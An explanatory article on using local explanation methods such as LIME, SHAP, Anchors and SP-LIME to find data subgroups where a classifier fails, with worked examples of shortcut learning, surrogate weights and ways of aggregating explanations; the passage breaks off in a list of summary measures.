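# Using LIME and other local explanations to find subgroups where a classifier fails

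## Subgroup failures and the reasons for looking for them with explanations

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or news articles into "real" and "fake". It learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Developers keep some labelled examples out of the training, and the classifier's error rate is the share of this held-out test set that it gets wrong. Because the error rate is an average, a classifier with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the time on some recognisable kind of input.

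An analyst can look for subgroup failures by explaining the classifier's predictions on a number of individual cases, then looking for a pattern across the explanations. A common tool for producing these explanations is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

### What an average leaves out

A subgroup is a set of inputs that share a property someone can describe, such as "age over 70 and low blood pressure". Some papers use the word "slice" instead. The support of a subgroup is the share of the dataset that falls in it, and its divergence is the error rate inside it minus the error rate on the whole dataset. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, define both for any combination I of attribute values in a dataset D:

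support(I) = |D(I)| / |D|

Δ(I) = f(D(I)) − f(D)

Here D(I) is the set of cases that match I, and f is the overall error rate, the false alarm rate, or the miss rate, depending on which the analyst cares about.

Suppose that a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong, and that 20 of those errors fall in a subgroup of 50 cases.

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole test set | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
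| Subgroup | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 30 | 3.2% |

The subgroup has a support of 5% and a divergence of 35 percentage points. Nobody could detect this from the overall error rate, which would also be 5% if the errors were spread evenly across all 1,000 cases. A subgroup contributes its support multiplied by its error rate to the overall error rate, here 0.05 × 40%, or two of the five percentage points. If the classifier got all 50 members wrong and made the same errors elsewhere, its overall error rate would still be only 8%.

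Gaps of this size occur in real data. *Divisi* (2025), a paper on an interactive tool for subgroup search, reports an income classifier with an error rate of 11.5% overall and 31.6% in a subgroup the tool found. Pastor and colleagues examined COMPAS, a commercial score of a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score wrongly marked 8.8% as high risk overall, and 30.8% among African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences.

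A subgroup failure is systematic if the error rate stays well above the overall rate on new data from the same subgroup. A large divergence in one test set could instead be due to chance. Twenty errors in 50 cases is an error rate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%, so chance is an unlikely cause, provided the analyst chose the subgroup before looking at the errors. Two errors in five cases is also 40%, but a classifier with a true error rate of 5% will make at least two errors in about 2% of groups of five, and a dataset contains very many such groups.

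### Errors in the test data and errors still to come

In the 1,000-case example, the errors are already in the labelled data, and someone only has to count them in the right subgroup. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar medical case. A model for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and then labelled the test images for drains. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, so the model did worst on the untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

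Other failures cause no errors in the test data. They come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no proper connection with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their locations. A rule based on location and a rule based on shape give the same answers on the first set of test images, so sorting the errors on those images cannot show which rule the network uses.

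Text corpora contain similar shortcuts. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a language model on Urdu news in which the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. The model reached an F1 score of 0.929 on a held-out fifth of that corpus (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). It failed on a second corpus, where both classes averaged around 165 words, labelling 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake although half were real. Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for this test, which cannot be right as an average over both classes, because a model that always answers "fake" on a balanced corpus scores about 0.33. The figure does fit the F1 score for the real articles alone.

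A shortcut can be spread across many features. In the English corpus that Verma (2026) audited in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, the name of a single news agency appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Removing that name, along with duplicates and revealing metadata, lowered the F1 of a simple word-based classifier only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left an F1 of 0.926, because the two classes differ in house style throughout. On an independent collection of political claims, Verma's classifiers ranked true against false barely better than chance, though some of the drop may come from the change of genre, since the claims are much shorter than news articles. The word-deletion result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a shortcut by reading explanations, because a list of the ten most influential words would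 include only a tiny part of what the classifier relies on.

The chest drain was also a shortcut. It showed up as errors because a fifth of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had no drain. If all of them had had one, the same model would have scored higher, and the test set would have contained no positive case on which the shortcut failed. The distinction therefore depends on whether the labelled data include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, rather than on what causes the failure.

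Data from other sources often supply such cases, but not reliably. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained detectors on X-rays whose positive and negative images came from different collections. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts, because patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both datasets. In question answering, according to *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), datasets that earlier researchers had used as independent tests contain the same types of shortcut as the training data.

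### Local explanations and surrogates

A local explanation describes why a model gave one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, for instance by ranking the features that matter most on average. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar recommends local methods for studying edge cases and unusual predictions, such as the one with the largest error. Otherwise, he considers global methods more useful for improving a model.

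Many local explanations consist of attributions, numbers that represent each input feature's contribution to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu for a patient, where "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. LIME gets these numbers from a local surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near a single input. (SHAP, another common family of methods, divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory.) A global surrogate tries to imitate the complex model everywhere. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the original model.

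An explanation can be faithful to the classifier near one patient but not near another. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter a good deal around one input and hardly at all over the dataset, or the reverse. The analyst therefore has to construct any statement about a subgroup, because it does not follow from a single explanation.

### The chain of inference

The work has four steps.

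1. Explain single predictions, either the wrong ones or a wider sample.
2. Combine the explanations, by averaging, clustering or simply reading them, and note what recurs.
3. Turn the recurring feature into a hypothesis about a subgroup, such as "the classifier fails on older patients with low blood pressure".
4. Collect labelled cases that fit the description, including those the classifier got right, and measure the error rate.

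The correct cases matter because the first three steps can make a subgroup look error-prone when its error rate is no higher than average. In the 1,000-case example, explanations of the 50 errors might show that 20 of them, or 40%, involve low blood pressure. The error rate among patients with low blood pressure is also 40%, but only because there are 50 such patients. If there were 500, the same 20 errors would give an error rate of 4%, below the overall 5%, and the 50 explanations could look exactly the same.

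The fourth step needs data from another source when the test set contains the same shortcut as the training set. Ribeiro and colleagues described a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. Its explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A second version, trained after many such features were removed, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%). A developer who chose by test accuracy would therefore have picked the version that did worse on the websites.

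DeGrave and colleagues altered the images instead. Their saliency maps, which highlight the regions that contribute most to a prediction, often picked out the laterality markers that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative collections. When the researchers swapped markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted toward the collection the marker came from, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This is good evidence that the detectors used the markers, but finding the error rate on a subgroup, such as healthy patients whose X-rays carry the marker style of the positive collection, requires counting errors on labelled cases.

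The last step can also give a negative result. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes searching the explanations of individual audio predictions for recurring sounds, then comparing recall with and without the suspected background sound. Models trained with the background sound generally did worse without it, but the pairing of dog and clock sounds gave no evidence of a shortcut, so a cue's presence in the training data does not prove that a model relies on it.

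### Why start from explanations

An analyst can measure subgroup error rates from the start, rather than waiting until the fourth step, only if the data has a column for the property that defines the subgroup. Often there is none. Nobody had recorded chest drains until the radiologist suspected them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that hospitals often run imaging models without the records of demographics, devices and image quality that an audit would need. Even plentiful records may not capture the relevant property. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model for detecting enlarged hearts on X-rays from a dataset with more than 80 annotated factors. The model's accuracy was 0.87 overall and between 0.80 and 0.94 in subgroups defined by those annotations. In groups that an algorithm formed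 from the images and the model's outputs, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, and the annotations could not fully account for several of these groups.

That result shows a need for something beyond the recorded columns, though clustering met that need rather than explanations. Explanations can help when a person can look at a highlighted patch of an image and name what it shows. This advantage mostly disappears with tabular data, because LIME can attribute a prediction only to features in the table.

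A second reason to use explanations is the number of possible subgroups. With ten attributes of four values each, an analyst can fix each attribute at one of its values or leave it open, which makes 5¹⁰ − 1, or nearly ten million, combinations. Explanations may narrow the search to features that the model uses. The algorithm of Pastor and colleagues typically covers every subgroup above a chosen support in seconds, so computing time is a less serious objection to exhaustive search than false alarms. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) calculates that eight tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. An analyst who looks for a pattern in hundreds of explanations runs a similar risk, but has no count of the tests to correct for.

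Finally, a developer who wants to repair a model needs to know why it makes errors, which an error rate does not show. A local explanation gives the reason for a prediction, but that may have nothing to do with why the prediction is wrong. *PERFEX* (Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman, 2022) gives a small example with two features, x and y. The classifier uses only x, but the labels are unreliable where y is high, so its accuracy is 0.72 on the 100 points with y above 10.96 and 1.0 on the other 200. A faithful explanation would attribute any of these 300 predictions to x, even though the subgroup in which the classifier fails is defined by y.

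## How LIME explains one prediction

LIME treats a classifier as a function f that takes an input x and returns the probability of a class. It runs f on many altered copies of x and fits a linear model, called the local surrogate, to the results. The weights of this model are the attributions. If there are several classes, LIME explains the probability of each one separately.

### From an input to a list of weights

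The copies have to differ from x in ways that a person can follow, but the classifier's own inputs are often unsuitable for this. A text classifier, for example, may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that have no meaning individually. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe x by a second vector of zeros and ones, x′, which they call the interpretable representation. For a text, each entry records whether a particular word is present. For an image, each entry records whether a superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels) is visible or greyed out.

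To make a perturbed sample z′, LIME keeps a random number of the ones in x′, chosen at random, and changes the rest to zeros. It then turns z′ back into an ordinary input z and records the classifier's output, f(z). The developers' blog post, *LIME* (2016), uses the sentence "I hate this movie", whose perturbed samples include "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate". If the output changes only when "hate" is missing, the linear model will give nearly all the weight to that word.

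Samples that resemble x should count for more than samples that do not. LIME weights each one with a proximity kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance measure, such as cosine distance for text, and σ is the kernel width. A sample identical to x has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ.

The explanation ξ(x) is the solution to a minimisation problem:

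ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| f(z) | The classifier's output for a perturbed sample |
| g(z′) | The surrogate's output for the same sample |
| G | The set of allowed surrogates, here all linear models |
| L | The surrogate's squared error, summed over the samples and weighted by proximity |
| Ω(g) | A penalty for complexity: zero if g uses at most K features, infinite if it uses more |

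The limit of K features keeps the explanation short enough to read. There are too many combinations of features to compare them all, so LIME approximates the best K in two stages. It first selects K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero. It then refits their weights by least squares, because the Lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps.

The result is a testable prediction about what would happen if parts of the input were missing. In the blog post, a random forest gives a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should lower the probability to about 0.31, and the post reports that it did.

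Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits. First, an explanation can only refer to features in the interpretable representation. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of superpixels will show this, because the tone belongs to the whole image. The same problem would arise with a classifier that fails on overexposed X-rays. Second, f may be highly nonlinear even near x, in which case no linear surrogate will be faithful. An analyst can look for this by checking how well the surrogate fits the perturbed samples.

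### Tables and quartiles

There is no obvious way to delete a patient's age as one can delete a word from a text. According to its documentation, the LIME library by default divides each continuous feature in a table into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training data. The explanation then refers to ranges, such as "age above 64", rather than exact values.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the procedure. For each perturbed sample, the software picks one of the four quartiles at random for each feature, then draws a value within it from a truncated normal distribution. The binary entry for that feature is 1 if the value lies in the same quartile as the original input's, and 0 otherwise. Because the software draws each feature independently, the samples lose the correlations in the data. A sample can combine a tall adult's height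 with a small child's weight, and the classifier's output for such a sample affects the explanation as much as any other.

The kernel also uses only quartiles, not exact values. A sample in a different quartile from the original on k features has a weight of exp(−k / 2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. The default ν in the library's source file, *lime tabular*, is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. The default explanation is not very local by this measure, because a sample that differs from the original on every feature still has a weight of exp(−0.89), or 0.41. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as √(0.75d) for d features, which would make that weight 0.51.

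Another consequence is that any two inputs in the same quartile on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random variation between runs. Suppose a model's output rises sharply at age 70 and the top quartile starts at 64. Patients aged 66 and 84 who match on everything else will get the same explanation, although the model gives them different outputs. An analyst who builds a subgroup from these explanations will set its boundary at 64, because LIME takes that boundary from the distribution of ages in the training data rather than from the model.

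### What the weights measure

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, as the number of perturbed samples grows, the weights settle on fixed values that can be written as a formula. Their proof assumes that f is bounded and that the final regression has no penalty and uses all the features, whereas the library by default selects features automatically. With p bins per feature and a wide kernel, the weight of feature j is

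βⱼ = p/(p − 1) · ( E[f | j in the same bin as x] − E[f] )

where E is an average over the perturbed samples. This is the same as the average output when feature j is in x's bin minus the average output when it is in any other bin.

LIME gives a weight of zero to any feature that the model ignores. If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature's weight depends only on that feature's function. For a linear model, each feature's weight is proportional to its coefficient in the model.

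The constant of proportionality can be zero, however. It equals the feature's average value in x's bin minus its average across the other bins, and the two averages can be equal when x is in a middle bin. Garreau and von Luxburg show this with a linear model of ten features and training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. For the same model and input, the weights were clearly different from zero with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five.

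With the library's weighting, the kernel width has no effect for a linear model. For a non-linear model trained on wine data, changing the width reversed the sign of at least one weight, so a feature that counted towards the prediction at one setting counted against it at another. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) had earlier analysed a simplified version of LIME that weights samples by their actual distance from x, and found that even a linear model was sensitive to the width. The model 10x₁ − 10x₂ uses its two features equally, but at a width of 1 their weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, and at a width of 0.53 the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

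Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel, which avoids the range where signs change. But the explanation is then no longer local in any useful sense. In the formula above, βⱼ depends on x only through the bin that contains feature j, so every patient in the top quartile for age gets the same weight for age, whatever their blood pressure. This is a serious drawback when looking for subgroups defined by a combination of values, such as "age over 70 and low blood pressure".

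### A rule with two conditions

The simplest case of a combination is a model that outputs 1 if features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. Suppose LIME explains an input with both features, and the four possible samples have equal weight.

| A | B | Model's output | Surrogate's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

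The best linear fit is g = −0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B. The weight of A is 0.5 because the model's output averages 0.5 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, and the same is true of B. The surrogate is off by 0.25 on every sample, so its total squared error is 0.25. The squared deviations of the model's outputs from their mean add up to 0.75, so R², the share of this variation that the surrogate reproduces, is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or about 0.67.

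The explanation gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each. It correctly identifies both features, but it does not show that the model outputs 1 only when both are present. A model that outputs 1 when *either* feature is present gets the same two weights and the same R². Only the intercept differs (+0.25 for the second model), and an analyst reading a chart of feature weights would have no reason to look at it. Yet the two models imply very different subgroups, since the first outputs 1 for one of the four combinations of A and B and the second for three.

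A narrow kernel would separate these two models. Close to the original input, removing one feature changes the output of the "and" model but not that of the "or" model, so the weights approach 1 for "and" and 0 for "or". The library's default kernel for tables is too wide to separate them well. For example, suppose a table has ten columns and a model outputs 1 only when A and B are each in a particular quartile. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas, the default kernel gives A and B a weight of 0.27 each for an input inside this subgroup, and R² is about 0.4. For an input that meets the condition on A but not the one on B, B's weight drops to −0.09, but A's is still 0.24, although changing A alone would not affect the prediction. If the rule has three conditions, the weights inside the subgroup fall to about 0.07 each and R² to about 0.16, so the explanation becomes weaker as the subgroup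 becomes more specific.

KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also fits a weighted linear model to perturbed samples, does not solve this problem. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) objects that LIME's kernel and penalty are heuristic choices, and derives the only ones that satisfy a set of axioms from game theory. For M features, a sample that keeps s of them has the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. This weight is high when a sample keeps almost all the features or almost none, whereas LIME's falls steadily with distance. It is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the model's average output. LIME does not guarantee this, and its surrogate in the table above gives 0.75 where the model gives 1. *An unexpected unity among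 methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of kernel makes a real difference to how the methods divide up non-linear effects. In the A-and-B example, the average output is 0.25 and the prediction is 1, so KernelSHAP divides the difference of 0.75 into 0.375 for each feature. These attributions have the correct sum, but they still don't show that the prediction depends on A and B occurring together.

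### Explanations in the form of rules

Some local explanations consist of rules instead of weights. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the team that developed LIME, gives the example of "This movie is not bad", which a model classifies as positive. LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight here, but the explanation doesn't show which other sentences that weight applies to, and a reader who applied it to a sentence containing "not good" would be misled. The paper's alternative is an anchor, a rule that is enough to determine the prediction whatever the rest of the input contains. Here the rule is that "not" and "bad" are both present.

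A rule R qualifies as an anchor for x if x satisfies it and its precision is high enough:

precision(R) = the share of perturbed samples satisfying R for which the model predicts the same class as for x

The paper uses a precision threshold of 0.95. The search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that raises the estimated precision the most, until the rule's precision is above the threshold with high confidence. In the A-and-B example, the empty rule has a precision of 25%, "A is present" has 50%, and "A and B are present" has 100%, so the search ends with that rule.

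Each anchor also has a coverage, the share of all perturbed samples that satisfy it. For tables, the perturbed samples come from rows of a validation dataset, so coverage is close to what the previous section called support. One anchor for a model of loan defaults predicts a good loan if the credit score is between 649 and 699 and the amount is between $5,400 and $10,000. An analyst can use such a rule to define a subgroup. But precision measures agreement with the model's prediction, not with the true label. An anchor for a misclassified loan describes a region where the model nearly always gives the same answer, and that answer may be right for most of the other loans there.

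An input can satisfy more than one sufficient rule, and an anchor gives only one of them. Pastor (2021), in *Pattern-based algorithms for Explainable AI*, illustrates this with Monk-1, an artificial dataset with six features, a to f, in which the class is 1 if a = b or if e = 1. The input in her example has a = 3, b = 3 and e = 1, so it meets both conditions. She explains a neural network's correct prediction for it in four ways:

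| Method | Explanation |
| --- | --- |
| LIME | A large weight for e, very small ones for a and b |
| SHAP | The largest value for e, then a and b |
| Anchors | The rule e = 1 |
| LACE | Two rules: e = 1, and a = 3 with b = 3 |

Pastor's thesis proposes LACE (Local Agnostic attribute Contribution Explanation). LACE takes the training cases most similar to x rather than generating perturbed samples, so it uses only combinations of values that really occur. It labels these neighbours with the model's predictions, trains a rule-based classifier on them, and keeps the rules that x satisfies. It measures a rule's importance by how far the predicted probability falls when the rule's features are unknown, which it simulates by averaging over their values in the data. It does the same for each feature and for all the rules combined. If removing the features in all the rules has nearly the same effect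 as removing every feature, the rules have captured what matters near x. If not, LACE repeats the process with more neighbours.

The combined measurement is necessary because a prediction can have more than one sufficient reason. In the Monk-1 example, removing a and b together hardly changes the prediction, since e = 1 is sufficient by itself. The probability drops sharply only when a, b and e are all removed. A naive Bayes classifier also predicted class 1 for the same input, but LACE explained that prediction with only the rule e = 1. This explanation is faithful to the classifier, because naive Bayes treats features as independent and cannot learn that a has to equal b.

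Pastor also tested whether the methods could recover rules she had planted. She chose a random combination of two or three attribute values in the COMPAS data, gave all matching training cases the same label, and trained a random forest on the result. Over 20 combinations, with 100 explanations each, LACE found the exact combination in 86% of cases on average and Anchors in 77%. Anchors more often added conditions that were not in the planted rule, which would make an analyst's subgroup too small.

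Both methods did much worse on longer rules. For decision tree models, Pastor compared each explanation with the tree's actual path to its decision. At a depth of two, LACE gave the exact path in 65% of cases and Anchors in 63%. At a depth of six, the figures were 16% and 9%, and most of the other explanations contained only some of the conditions. Requiring an exact match is strict, because some conditions on a long path may make no difference to the prediction. But when the missing conditions do matter, the shorter rule covers a larger group than the tree's path does.

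## Choosing and averaging explanations to describe a whole model

An analyst who explains 1,000 predictions with ten features each has up to 10,000 weights, which is too many to read. The analyst can choose a few explanations that represent the rest, or combine the weights into a single score for each feature. LIME's developers did both in their 2016 paper, using the scores to decide which explanations to show.

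### SP-LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues call their selection method submodular pick, or SP-LIME. The analyst sets a budget B, the number of explanations that someone is willing to read. SP-LIME explains all n cases and puts the results in a matrix W, with one row per case and one column per interpretable feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of feature j's weight in the explanation of case i, or zero if that explanation leaves the feature out. The global importance of a feature is the square root of its column's sum:

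Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ )

The value of a set of cases V is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations. The paper calls this the set's coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage of an anchor:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · 1[ Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V ]

SP-LIME looks for the set of at most B cases with the highest coverage. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so SP-LIME builds one greedily, starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the case that raises coverage the most. A feature counts only once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it, so the gain from adding a given case never increases as the set grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

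Suppose features A, B, C and D appear in the explanations of 900, 400, 144 and 9 cases, always with a weight of 1. Their importances are then 30, 20, 12 and 3. The gains for three candidate cases are as follows.

| Case | Features in its explanation | Gain as the first pick | Gain after case 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A and B | 50 | |
| 2 | A and C | 42 | 12 |
| 3 | C and D | 15 | 15 |

With a budget of two, SP-LIME picks case 1 and then case 3. Case 2 has the second-highest total, but most of it comes from A, which the reader has already seen.

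The method works for text because a word is the same feature in every document, but as it stands it doesn't work for images, where a superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing superpixels by properties such as their colour histograms, but leave this for future work.

### What a small budget leaves out

In the example, the reader sees feature D only because the explanation for case 3 also contains C. If that explanation had contained D alone, its gain would have been 3, and SP-LIME would have picked case 2 instead. The reader therefore sees a feature that explains nine cases only if it appears alongside more common ones or the budget is large enough to include it. The square root reduces this disadvantage by making the importances of A and D differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

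The selection can also miss combinations of features. Once cases 1 and 3 are in the set, case 2 adds nothing, because A and C have each appeared already. If A is "age over 70" and C is "low blood pressure", the reader has seen both conditions but no patient who meets both. Selecting more cases wouldn't necessarily help, because a case doesn't count for more when it has A and C together.

None of these calculations use the true labels. SP-LIME chooses cases to show which features the model uses, so it is no more likely to choose a misclassified case than a similar case that the model classifies correctly.

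The software's defaults make small subgroups even harder to see. According to its documentation, the LIME library explains 1,000 randomly sampled cases and returns five explanations of up to ten features each. If a subgroup has nine members in a dataset of 10,000, the sample has a 39% chance of missing them all. The library can explain the full dataset instead, but this takes time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed just under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest on a laptop, so 100,000 predictions would have taken about three and a half days. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, calls the need to explain every case a major challenge for SP-LIME. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) addresses the same problem for anchors, which it combines into a list of the terms that matter most across a collection of documents.

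It is also unclear how much more varied the chosen cases are than a random selection. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) measured the average distance from each selected case to its nearest neighbour in the selection. Compared with random selection, submodular pick gave a slightly larger distance for the feature importances (0.63 against 0.60) but a smaller one for the features themselves (3.20 against 3.75). This comparison gives little reason to expect that five chosen explanations will span a dataset, though it is a single result from a paper that proposes a competing method, and SP-LIME does not aim to maximise distance.

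*Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery* (Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues, 2021) points out that SP-LIME chooses explanations without stating where each one applies, and instead fits one surrogate to each described subgroup. On 2,000 software incidents, 25 such surrogates imitated the model almost as well as 2,000 separate local ones. This suggests that the explanations of individual cases were highly redundant, though the surrogates were again fitted to the model's predictions and not to its errors.

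### Signed and absolute averages

An analyst can avoid choosing cases by averaging each feature's attributions over the whole dataset. If φᵢⱼ is the attribution of feature j in case i, the two simplest averages are:

signed average = (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢⱼ

mean absolute value = (1/n) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

A signed average shows whether a feature tends to raise or lower the model's output, but positive and negative attributions cancel. For example, if low blood pressure strongly shifts the output in one direction for 50 patients out of 1,000, and blood pressure shifts it slightly in the other direction for everyone else, the average can be close to zero.

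| | Cases | Attribution in each case | Signed average | Mean absolute value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subgroup | 50 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Everyone else | 950 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Whole dataset | 1,000 | | 0.001 | 0.039 |

The signed average over the dataset is almost zero, so blood pressure looks irrelevant. The mean absolute value is 0.039, which shows that the model uses the feature. However, a feature with an attribution of 0.039 for every patient would get the same score. Taking absolute values prevents cancellation but discards the direction of the effect, and it does not make the subgroup any easier to see.

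A feature's SHAP values can have opposite signs within a single class. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes a simulated dataset in which a neural network's SHAP values for one class formed two clusters. In one cluster, Feature 0 had a positive SHAP value and Feature 1 a negative one, and in the other the signs were reversed. Averaging over the whole class would cancel at least part of both effects, but the paper's averages within each cluster preserve them.

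The mean absolute value is the usual choice. SHAP's *bar plot* documentation defines global importance this way, and all ten developers interviewed by Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) in *Summarize with Caution* used rankings based on it somewhere in their work. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation, ranking features this way gives more weight to broad average effects and less to rare but large ones. The same documentation recommends sorting by the maximum absolute value to find features that matter a great deal for individual people.

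A low mean absolute SHAP value does not prove that the model ignores a feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. The function depends on Feature 1, yet the SHAP value of Feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring. This can happen because SHAP combines feature values from different cases, and so evaluates the function at points off the ring, where its outputs can be set to cancel the effect. The example is artificial, and they do not estimate how often real models behave like this. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values, and prove that a feature with a small average can then be discarded safely.

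### Three ways of ranking words

The most direct test of SP-LIME's importance score is in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* by van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019). They argue that the square-root score assumes that attributions from different cases are comparable and that a feature which occurs more often has a larger effect. The second assumption is doubtful for text, because words such as "the" can collect a high total from many tiny weights.

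Their first alternative averages a word's absolute weights over the explanations in which its weight is not zero. This table compares the resulting scores in an invented set of 3,000 documents.

| Word | Documents it explains | Weight in each | Square-root score | Mean over all documents | Mean per occurrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A common, strong word | 900 | 1 | 30 | 0.3 | 1 |
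| A rare, strong word | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.003 | 1 |
| "the" | 2,500 | 0.05 | 11.2 | 0.042 | 0.05 |

Both the square-root score and the ordinary mean rank "the" above the rare word. The mean per occurrence gives the two strong words the same score, which makes it the most useful of the three for finding small subgroups. It is also the most affected by chance, because a word that occurs only once can rank first if its weight is large.

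This mean has an assumption of its own, namely that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that is decisive for one class and irrelevant to others gets a middling average. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore propose another score, which multiplies the square-root importance by a factor for how far the word's influence is concentrated in one predicted class:

I_H = ( 1 − (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min) ) · I

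Here H is the entropy of the word's importance across the classes. It is zero if all the importance is in one class and highest if it is spread evenly. The factor is therefore close to 1 for a word tied to a single class and close to 0 for a word like "the". It does not raise the low square-root score of a rare word.

The researchers tested the three scores on two models. One was a neural network that classified sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with an accuracy of 0.85. The other sorted posts into 20 newsgroups, with an accuracy of about 0.75. For each score, they deleted the highest-ranked words from every document one at a time, up to 20 per sentence or 50 per post, and recorded the average drop in the predicted class's probability. If a ranking is good, the first few deletions should cause a large drop.

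The square-root score did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and its first deletions had no more effect than random ones. The mean per occurrence and the class-weighted score both did clearly better. The mean was slightly ahead on the reviews, and the class-weighted score was ahead by more on the newsgroups, which fits the reasoning behind that score because the newsgroups had 20 classes to distinguish.

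This is strong evidence against using the square-root score to rank words, at least for these two models. It is weaker evidence against SP-LIME, which uses the score to choose documents and then shows their explanations in full. The test also averages over all documents, so it cannot show which score is best for a small subgroup. Nine documents in a test set of 3,000 can change the average drop in probability by at most 0.003.

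### Other summaries, and averages within a group

Okeson and colleagues compared the mean absolute value with three other ways of summarising a feature's SHAP values:

- the range, from the lowest value to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of cases in which the feature is among the three most influential.

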